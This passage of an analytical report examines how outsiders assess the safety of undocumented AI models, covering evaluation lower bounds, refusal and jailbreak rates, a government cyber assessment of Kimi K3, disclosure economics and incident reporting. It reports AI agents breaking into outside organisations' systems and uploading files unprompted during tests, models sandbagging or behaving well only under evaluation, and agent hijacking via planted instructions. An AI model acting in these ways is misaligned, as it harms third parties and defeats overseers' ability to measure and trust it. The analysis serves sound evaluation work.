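An outsider's result, like a developer's own, is only a lower bound on what a model can do. The success rate depends on the set-up, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. An attacker will look for the best set-up available to them, so the rate that matters is the highest that any of those set-ups would achieve. The tester has measured the rate for one set-up and usually doesn't know how far below the maximum it is.

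Weak elicitation is the most common reason for a gap. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budget (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). It capped each attempt at 500,000 weighted tokens on that test and one million on its hacking test. Equal limits make comparisons between models fair, but they also mean CAISI did not test what V4 Pro could do with ten times the budget.

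Refusals can hide ability as well. A model that declines to attack a simulated server fails the task, and in the results this looks the same as a model that tried and couldn't. With an open-weight model, the tester can weaken the refusals first, but an outsider can't do this with a closed model. A low hacking score from a customer account may therefore reflect a weak model or a good filter, and the difference matters if an attacker later gets past the filter.

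A model that recognises a test might also behave unusually well, or sandbag. The nine tests in Zhang and colleagues' study of severe risks include one for each behaviour. On the test for faking good behaviour under evaluation, 14 models had an average safety rate of 95%. On the sandbagging test, the average was about 73%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with 86%. These results are mildly reassuring about the first behaviour and less so about the second, but a model good enough at recognising tests could distort them too.

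A joint report published through the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The report is a political document that argues for building an American alternative, but the logic behind its warning is sound and applies to models from any country. Testers can try only a finite number of prompts, so they could run thousands without triggering a behaviour that appears only in response to one rare phrase.

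If a developer trained its model on the benchmark, memorised answers can make the score overstate what the model would do on a fresh task, and the lower bound then holds only for the questions in the test. Evaluators usually address this by keeping some tests private. DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's results on well-known public tests agreed. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and 97% on a mathematics competition, against 91% and 92% for Opus 4.6. But V4 Pro scored 44% against 60% for Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites software in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on a semi-private set of abstract puzzles.

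CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The gap between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, since a company can also make its model look better by choosing which results to report. Either way, the outside test showed that a reader who had only DeepSeek's figures would have overestimated the model.

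### Why refusals do not limit the risk of an open-weight model

Outsiders can easily measure how often a model refuses malicious requests. In September 2025, CAISI, which is part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of the three, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

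The hijacking result is useful to a business that wants to build a product on the model, because the business has every reason to leave the safeguards in place. An assessor can conclude from the jailbreak result that a malicious user would have had little trouble getting past those safeguards.

Even if R1-0528 had complied with only 8% of the malicious requests, that would have been weak evidence about misuse. A good refusal score describes only the unmodified model, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Removing them is cheap compared with training a model, both for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released without a safety evaluation, and for other open-weight models.

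A bad result on refusals therefore shows that misuse takes no effort, while a good one shows only that it takes a little. After a good result, the assessor still has to ask what the model could do for someone who made that effort. Only a capability test can help with this, preferably on a copy of the model without refusals.

A good result on a refusal test is stronger evidence of safety for a closed model than for an open-weight one, because attackers have to go through the developer's service. But the result is no longer reliable once the developer changes the product or somebody discovers a new jailbreak.

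Counting refusals also doesn't show whether the answers were useful. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, defines uplift as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model gives them. A fluent but wrong answer about explosives provides no uplift, but a simple count would record it as a safety failure. The article describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to questions drawn from a list of 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. That is about 92 responses per model, fewer than one for each kind of misuse, so the pilot is better suited to finding broad patterns than to ruling out a specific misuse of a specific model.

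### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, which they updated on 12 August. The assessment is the best example so far of governments testing a model quickly without relying on the developer's safety documents.

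*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. The first, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit in stages, from triggering a crash, through reading and writing memory that should be off limits, to running any program on the target (arbitrary code execution).

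The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |
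| Full network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

As of June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports ExploitBench scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for a closed American model. K3 therefore raised the level of hacking ability available in a downloadable model, but stayed well behind the closed American models.

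K3's safeguards did not prevent it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. The two institutes ran the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The comparison is therefore a reasonably fair measure of ability, but it does not show what the public can get from each model, because the American products normally have those safeguards on. The comparison also required access that ordinary customers of the American companies don't have.

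K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, so it probably cannot do this reliably in the tested set-up. But if it had a 7% chance of succeeding on each task, it would still fail all 41 about one time in 20. More computing time or better tools might also change the result. The test therefore does not establish what a skilled attacker could get from K3.

The single success on the network attack matters more than the average because it shows that K3 can complete the whole chain without help. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the test is weak evidence of how reliable K3 is. But an attacker who can retry may not need reliability. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is nearly 90%.

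Real networks are harder to attack in some ways than the simulation, which had no defenders, did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate path to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems, where somebody has directed the model to attack and given it initial access. The average of 17 steps can also overstate K3's progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so K3 had typically done less than half of the work when it stopped about halfway through the steps.

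The assessment covered only cyberattacks, not biological or chemical weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than those of the other models, whose estimates drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The assessment does not support a general conclusion that K3 is safe or that it is dangerous.

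Agarwal's audit, published on 10 August, covered some of the missing subjects, including honesty, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks and knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. He compared K3 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The range is welcome, but one person's audit is weaker evidence than an assessment by two institutes with their own private tests and privileged access to the leading models.

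### Why one result cannot stand in for another

Outsiders may want to fill the gaps with a general measure of ability, such as the one CAISI calculates and publishes using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model succeeds is σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises the more its ability exceeds the difficulty.

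CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology site, Kimi K2.5 scored about 200 points below V4 Pro, which would put its success rate on the same task at about 25%. This is a useful outside measure of K2.5's general ability, but it does not cover refusals or misuse.

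The formula gives a model with higher ability a better predicted chance on every task, so it can't represent a model that is strong in one subject and weak in another. V4 Pro, for example, beat Opus 4.6 on competition mathematics but scored lower on hacking, an estimated 32% against 46%. An assessor who estimated V4 Pro's hacking ability from its mathematics results would have set it far too high.

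Kimi K3 may be a more extreme case. The Decoder contrasts its strong general benchmark scores with its weak cyber results and offers a possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would teach a model much about programming but very little about exploits. This explanation is speculative and rests on an accusation. If it is right, K3's general scores are a poor guide to its hacking ability, and its hacking scores would be a poor guide to its ability in subjects that the filters treat differently.

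Even two tests of the same kind can rank models differently. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 on the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench, compared with 42.2 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On Cybench, another hacking benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 and gpt-oss scored 49.5. Either result alone would have misleadingly suggested that one model was clearly better at hacking.

Safety rankings are at least as unstable. Zhang and colleagues placed Kimi K2 Thinking first of 14 models across nine severe risks, with an average safety rate of 74.9%. It scored best on a test of hazardous knowledge, but its 1.1% on manipulation tied with a ByteDance model for last, while GPT-4o scored 33.3%. The same study tested harmful content separately, and the Kimi series was in the lowest of four tiers. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but scored 100% on a test concerning AI research.

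Kimi's first place also depends on the researchers' choice to take an unweighted average of the nine scores. Kimi led GPT-4o by only 1.3 points, and if manipulation counted double, GPT-4o would come first and Kimi third. The manipulation scores differ by multiples of 1.1 points, which suggests that the test had about 90 items and Kimi passed one. That is enough to show a serious weakness, but no decision should be based on a ranking that a point or two could change.

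A second Chinese group found reversals by attacking the models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 94 kinds of risk, first with direct requests and then with five kinds of jailbreak. Meta's Llama models looked robust on basic content safety under direct requests, but their failure rates rose several-fold or more under attack, while those of Anthropic's Claude models stayed low and in some cases fell. Most of the models did well on familiar subjects such as hate speech and privacy, but much worse on autonomous action, scientific misuse and loss of control. A developer that publishes results only on the familiar subjects, or an outsider who tests only those, would therefore miss the areas where most models are weaker.

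Tong and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek had optimised for long reasoning. Speciale was less safe on several measures. They attribute this to a trade-off between reasoning and safety. One pair of models can't establish such a trade-off, but the comparison does show that it is risky to assume one model's safety results apply to a variant.

In one evaluation, the DeepSeek series ranked close behind Claude on overall safety, which seems to conflict with the 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528. Both results may be right, because the two tests used different models, attacks, questions and scoring methods. An assessor with only one of these results should say which version and attack it covers, and treat results for other versions and attacks as missing.

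### Time, cost and the choice of models

Outside evaluators have become faster. The table lists the evaluations of individual Chinese models, including the one that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI.

| Model | Released | Outside result | Delay | Subjects | Who decided to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, cost | US government |
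| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Capability including cyber, censorship | US government |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | A month at most | Capability including cyber, cost | US government |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Cyber | US and UK governments |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 25 days | Honesty, persuasion, jailbreaks and others | Independent auditor |
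| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | August 2026 | Late November 2026 | About 3 months | Five areas, including biological harm and loss of control | DeepSeek, which paid |

The first K3 result came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Whether a result comes before or after the weights matters more than whether it takes seven days or 25, because an earlier warning can still affect the release. Producing a result that quickly meant running a narrow test. The broadest evaluation in the table took about three months and had the developer's cooperation.

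Computing costs need not be high. One attempt at the simulated network attack could use up to 100 million tokens. At DeepSeek's May 2026 prices for V4 Pro, that many tokens would cost $174 as new input or $348 as output. Input that the service has already processed would cost only $1.45 for the same amount, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. Ten attempts would therefore cost less than $3,500, and probably much less. The leading closed models are more expensive. The accidental GPT-5.2 Pro run, for example, cost $6,000.

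Outsiders who run the weights themselves also have to pay for hardware. The largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes, more than any single GPU can hold, and the biggest Chinese models need similar equipment. But good private tests are probably the scarcest resource. Experts had to build the simulated company network by hand, and a test loses much of its value once its answers are on the internet.

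Governments chose most of the models in the table for their own reasons. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and to look for security flaws and foreign influence. In the 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear "that American AI dominates". CAISI's key findings on DeepSeek and Kimi accordingly cover how far the models trail American ones, what they cost and how closely they follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. They include no result on biological weapons, one of the main things an assessor of an undocumented model would want to know about.

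The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the US and China, while an independent index shows a fairly steady one. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found a shrinking gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models, from six to ten months at the start of 2025 to four to seven months. The CAISI and UK AISI findings don't strictly contradict each other, because CAISI compares countries across many subjects and UK AISI compares open with closed models on hacking, but they show how much the reported gap can depend on the question asked.

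The suspicion of bias is reasonable, but CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro has some protection against it. CAISI fixed the benchmarks in advance, described its settings, and reported results that favoured DeepSeek, including lower costs than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. V4 Pro's weights are public, so anyone can rerun the public benchmarks. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests that CAISI and UK AISI ran on American models with the models' safeguards off.

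Outside evaluators also focus on famous models. DeepSeek and Moonshot account for every row of the table. None of these evaluations, nor either of the Chinese test suites, covers Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September's top-scoring open-weight model. Testing popular models first is sensible if popularity tracks exposure. In their first months, for example, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1. But a malicious user needs only one copy and will choose a model for its abilities, so failing to test a capable but little-used model can leave a serious gap in what outsiders know.

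## What may be inferred from a developer's silence?

When no one has published safety results for a model, some people treat the developer's silence as close to an admission of bad results, because a company with good results would surely want to show them. Others reply that a lack of published evidence that a model is safe is not evidence that it is unsafe. Either view can be right, depending on the developer.

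A lack of evidence for a claim counts against it only when the evidence would probably have appeared if the claim were true. Someone who looks around a small garden and sees no elephant can conclude that there isn't one, but the same look is almost worthless as evidence about fleas. To interpret a developer's silence about an undocumented model, the assessor has to ask how likely the developer would be to stay silent if the model were safe, and how likely if it were not.

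### How far silence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines those two likelihoods. If P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, then

P(pass | silence) = P(silence | pass) × P(pass) ÷ P(silence)

Here "pass" means the model would pass a sound safety assessment, whether or not anyone has run one. P(pass) is the prior, the assessor's estimate before considering the silence.

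Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior probability that a developer's model would pass is 0.70, and that 30% of developers whose models would pass stay silent, compared with 90% of those whose models would fail. Out of 100 developers, 70 have models that would pass, and 21 of them stay silent. The other 30 have models that would fail, and 27 of them stay silent. Since 21 of the 48 silent developers have models that would pass, silence lowers the probability from 0.70 to 21/48, or about 0.44. The table repeats the calculation with other invented rates of silence.

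| Silent, if the model would pass | Silent, if it would fail | Probability of passing, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.44 |
| 85% | 95% | 0.68 |

A developer's silence is stronger evidence of a poor model when almost every developer with a good model publishes, but it mostly reflects local custom if hardly anyone does.

In SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese models, about 95% had no safety disclosure. If 100 models had that rate of silence, 30 would fail under the same invented prior. Even if all 30 were among the 95 silent models, the other 65 silent models would pass, so the probability that a silent model passes would be 0.68, down from 0.70 for all models. The rate of silence may be lower for flagship models, but where 95% of models are undocumented, silence is very weak evidence that a model is unsafe. An assessor who distrusts such a model needs some other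 reason, such as a failed outside test.

An assessor's conclusion depends as much on the prior as on the silence. With the rates of 30% and 90%, an assessor who starts with a prior probability of 0.90 ends at 0.75, while one who starts at 0.50 ends at 0.25, so they disagree about the model even though they interpret the silence the same way.

The rates also change with time. On launch day, a missing card may only mean that the card is late. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's for Grok 4 both appeared within weeks, so their absence on launch day was weak evidence that either company had nothing to publish. After six months, lateness is a much less plausible explanation.

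Assessors can also count the same silence several times. Suppose a developer publishes nothing on five subjects, and the assessor applies the rates of 30% and 90% to each separately. The probability of passing then drops from 0.70 to about 0.01. That would be correct only if the developer had made five independent decisions. If it doesn't publish model cards at all, one policy explains all five gaps, and the right figure is still about 0.44. Five gaps in an otherwise full card are more suspicious, because the developer evidently had the chance to fill them.

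Finally, the assessor has to be sure that the developer was silent about the model in question. The researchers who criticised the lack of a card for GPT-5.4 Pro had overlooked OpenAI's earlier explanation.

### Why silence might mark the worst

The rates in these examples are arbitrary. Economists have tried to work out what they should be if everyone acts sensibly. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's paper on warranties and product quality and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that under certain conditions nearly everyone should disclose, a result economists call unravelling.

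Imagine five developers whose models have safety ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its own rating and can prove it, and customers pay according to the rating they expect. If all five stay silent, customers expect the average, which is 3, so the developer with the 5 does better by publishing. Customers then know that any silent developer has a 4 or less, and they expect 2.5. Now the developer with the 4 publishes, and the expected rating of the rest drops to 2. The developer with the 3 publishes next, followed by the one with the 2. Only the developer with the 1 has no reason to publish, and customers correctly conclude that a silent developer has the worst model.

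If this argument applied to AI companies, assessors could treat every undocumented model as the worst possible one. It depends on several assumptions:

- Developers can withhold a result but cannot falsify it.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Everybody knows that each developer has the result.
- The audience agrees on which results are good, and rewards them.
- The audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

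Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the assumption that disclosure is free. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* covers it alongside the original result. A simple version replaces the five ratings with a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Publishing costs *c*, and developers publish when their quality is above a threshold *t*, so silent developers have an average quality of *t*/2. A developer at the threshold gains as much from publishing, *t* − *c*, as from silence, *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, the worst 20% stay silent. With a cost of 0.3, the worst 60% do, including some with better-than-average models.

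### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

The fourth and fifth assumptions may fail too, but the third is the most doubtful for AI, since outsiders cannot tell an unpublished test from one that the developer never ran. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) studies the same problem among company managers, who may or may not have a forecast of next year's earnings. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the idea further. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent without revealing it, and only some of the information comes out.

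The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let quality again lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A developer has evidence of its model's quality with probability *p*. It publishes free of charge if the quality is at least *t*. There are two kinds of silent developer:

- Some have no evidence. Their share of all developers is 1 − *p*, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Some have evidence of a quality below *t*. Their share is *pt*, and their average quality is *t*/2.

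The average quality of all silent developers is therefore

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this average has to equal *t*. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

With *s* standing for the square root of 1 − *p*, the positive solution is *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

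By the same algebra, the share of developers who stay silent is *s*, and the share of silent developers who are hiding a bad result is 1 − *s*.

| Probability of having evidence (*p*) | Threshold, and average quality of the silent (*t*) | Silent developers | Silent developers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

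If only half of developers test their models, silence lowers the expected quality from 0.50 to 0.41, and most silent developers have no result to withhold. If 90% test, silence lowers it to 0.24, and about two-thirds of silent developers are withholding a poor result. As *p*, the share that test, approaches 1, the quality threshold for disclosure approaches zero and nearly all developers disclose, as in the original unravelling argument.

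Confirmation that a developer ran a test is therefore useful even without the result. Before Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser, tried to reassure people by writing that xAI had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, an outsider might have put *p*, the probability that it had run them, at 0.5. An outsider who believed him would have raised *p* to nearly 1 and had more reason to suspect that the results were bad, because xAI still had not released them.

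### Whether people are suspicious enough

Unravelling also requires an audience that thinks through what silence implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. The players also stated their beliefs, so the researchers could see whether a receiver who trusted a silent sender had misjudged the situation.

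Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' expectations of this leniency were accurate on average, so they did not withhold by mistake.

In the example with five ratings, suppose the developers rated 1 and 2 stay silent, and customers guess that the silent developers average 2.5 when the true average is 1.5. Both developers gain from silence, so neither has a reason to publish. If customers guessed 1.5, the developer rated 2 would publish. An audience that judges silence too leniently therefore overestimates the silent developers and also gets less information.

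The finding about feedback is the most relevant to AI. Receivers who learn the truth after each round have a chance to correct an overly generous guess. People who assess AI models rarely get that chance, because a withheld result may never come out, or may come out only after the model is obsolete. A VoxEU column about the experiments concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

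A simple laboratory game differs from a professional assessment because its receivers have little reason to investigate, while a specialist may know a developer's habits well. Specialists can also err in the other direction, as the researchers did with GPT-5.4 Pro. The experiments are better evidence about ordinary customers than about the few people who read system cards professionally.

### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

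Developers risk embarrassment or worse if they publish false results, but they can publish only the favorable true ones, as DeepSeek may have done with V4 Pro. An assessor therefore has to look for omissions within a model card as well as for a missing card.

An assessor should draw a stronger conclusion when a developer omits facts that are easy and safe to publish than when it omits sensitive details. Details of how testers drew out a model's knowledge of pathogens might help an attacker, and a full description of a private test can make the test useless. But a developer can say that it ran a biology evaluation, and name the model version and outside experts involved, with almost no effort or risk.

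Silence about capability tests is an ambiguous signal because the audience for safety results doesn't agree on what counts as good news. A high score on a hacking test alarms a regulator but may attract a security company. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, was both a warning about the model's ability and an advertisement for it. A developer may also be silent because its model is weak and it has nothing impressive to report. That model could be quite safe, at least with respect to dangerous capabilities. Silence about safeguards is less ambiguous, because almost nobody outside the company benefits from filters that fail.

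It is also unclear how much customers reward safety results. A business choosing a coding model can compare price and performance without ever opening the card. If buyers don't react to safety results, a developer with excellent ones gains little by publishing them, and unravelling doesn't start. This may be why commitments, laws and public criticism have been more prominent than lost sales in disputes about missing cards.

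Dye's *p* is fixed, but AI developers can also influence whether they have evidence, because they decide which tests to run. A company that would have to report or act on a bad result may prefer not to look. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a test will force a three-month delay. Skipping the test saves almost a month on average, and the company can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that badly designed rules can encourage this. If a company has to report only when it does a risk assessment, and nothing sets a minimum standard for the assessment, it has a reason to do a weaker one or none.

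A developer that avoids testing for this reason probably has some suspicion about what the test would show and doesn't run it because of that suspicion, unlike the managers in Dye's model, who are innocently uninformed. The average untested model may then be well below 0.5, and the thresholds in the table would be too generous.

Silence remains ambiguous even where the law requires disclosure. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms under such a duty still weigh costs and benefits, since they pay a penalty only if they are caught. In its model, how much firms disclose depends on factors including how often they receive information, what counts as material and how large the damages are. Silence is stronger evidence where disclosure is required than where it is not, but how much stronger depends on the chance of getting caught.

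### "No reported incidents"

Assessors often also have to interpret the absence of any report that a model has caused harm. Events in 2026 provide an unusually good test of whether a lack of reports indicates a lack of harm, because several companies published or confirmed incidents months after they happened.

Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all broke into other organisations' systems in spring 2026, but an assessor looking on 15 July would have found no public report of any of these break-ins. The table gives the dates for these cases and for a less serious one at OpenAI, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet during a test without being told to.

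| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Became public | From event to publication | From knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, breaches during tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest | 6 days |
| Google, breaches during tests | May 2026 | End of July | 18 September | 110 to 140 days | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 23 September | 97 days | At least 6 weeks |
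| OpenAI, unauthorised upload | October 2025 | Not stated | 16 September 2026 | 320 to 350 days | Unknown |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July, identified all three incidents by the next day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published three days later. Most of the delay in disclosure therefore came before anyone knew of the incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them.

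Google, by contrast, detected the incidents in July but confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports Google's explanation that the incidents did not require public disclosure because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model. Google had told the affected companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. For seven weeks, some people knew about the incidents but there was no public record of them.

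The Australian case combined both kinds of delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age's timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI e-mailed the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 10 September, Australian time. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. The e-mail went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later.

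The government then kept quiet too. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not announce the breach until two weeks after the e-mail. Albanese called the delay in telling the government "way too long" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing on 6 October and said the company had learnt it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

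Outside testers did not supply the missing information. The incidents at Anthropic and Google, along with others at OpenAI and Meta, happened during tests by the same security firm, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. According to Anthropic, however, it notified Irregular first, on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI two days later. When only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced incidents, Irregular declined to say whether there were more, and The Record noted that Irregular's later report again gave no total. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm timed its report to follow its customers' public comments. That may be a reasonable courtesy, but it means an assessor cannot treat the tester's silence and the developer's silence as independent evidence.

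All of these discoveries began when a victim, Hugging Face, noticed an intrusion. It announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic started its review because of that announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review after the same incident. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public might have learned of the others much later or not at all.

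The delays in the table are probably shorter than the typical delay, because the table covers only incidents that somebody eventually found and made public and leaves out any that are still secret.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a serious incident in its first three months. If only 5% of such incidents are public by the end of that period, then by Bayes' rule a clean record lowers the probability from 20% to about 19%. If 70% are public after a year, a still-clean record lowers it to about 7%. These numbers are also invented, but delays of three months or more make the first case realistic for most current models. Developers now replace their models so quickly that a model may be off the market before its incident record is informative.

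A clean record is more informative if the developer has searched for incidents. Incidents can be very rare. Anthropic found six problem runs among 141,006, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were one in 10,000, a developer that checked 1,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of finding anything. It would need to find no incidents in about 30,000 runs, using a search that would catch every case, to say with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000. A developer's statement that it knows of no incidents is therefore weak evidence unless it also says how many runs it checked and what it looked for.

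Reporting rules could make incidents more likely to become public. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing American state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach, so for now much depends on what companies choose to disclose. After Reuters reported on another episode, which OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company admitted that its practices needed to expand, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

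On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure framework and reports of six incidents it had not disclosed before, including the one from October 2025 (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). It had told the Australian agency about the Medicare breach six days earlier, but the breach was still not public, so a reader would have been wrong to treat the six reports as a complete list.

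The framework should make OpenAI's silence about simple incidents more informative. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets as six business days for incidents that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable. A breach like the Australian one would probably fall in that group. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, the company promised in October to alert affected organisations as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but set no deadline. A month without news from OpenAI is thus some evidence against a minor incident and much weaker evidence against a serious one.

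## How should missing evidence be scored?

Anyone who gives a safety assessment a numerical score has to decide what to enter for items that have no evidence, and that choice can affect the score more than the evidence does.

Two hypothetical developers are assessed on ten items, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. Developer A publishes results for nine items, averaging 0.6. Developer B publishes results for only three, averaging 0.9. Depending on how missing results are scored, A scores twice as high as B, B scores 50% higher than A, or the scores do not rank them.

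### Five rules for the same gaps

In the formulas below, *x* is the average of the published items and *c* is the coverage, which is 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. The assessor's estimate of a missing item is *g*, here 0.2.

| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing items as zero | *cx* | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Leave them out and average the rest | *x* | 0.60 | 0.90 |
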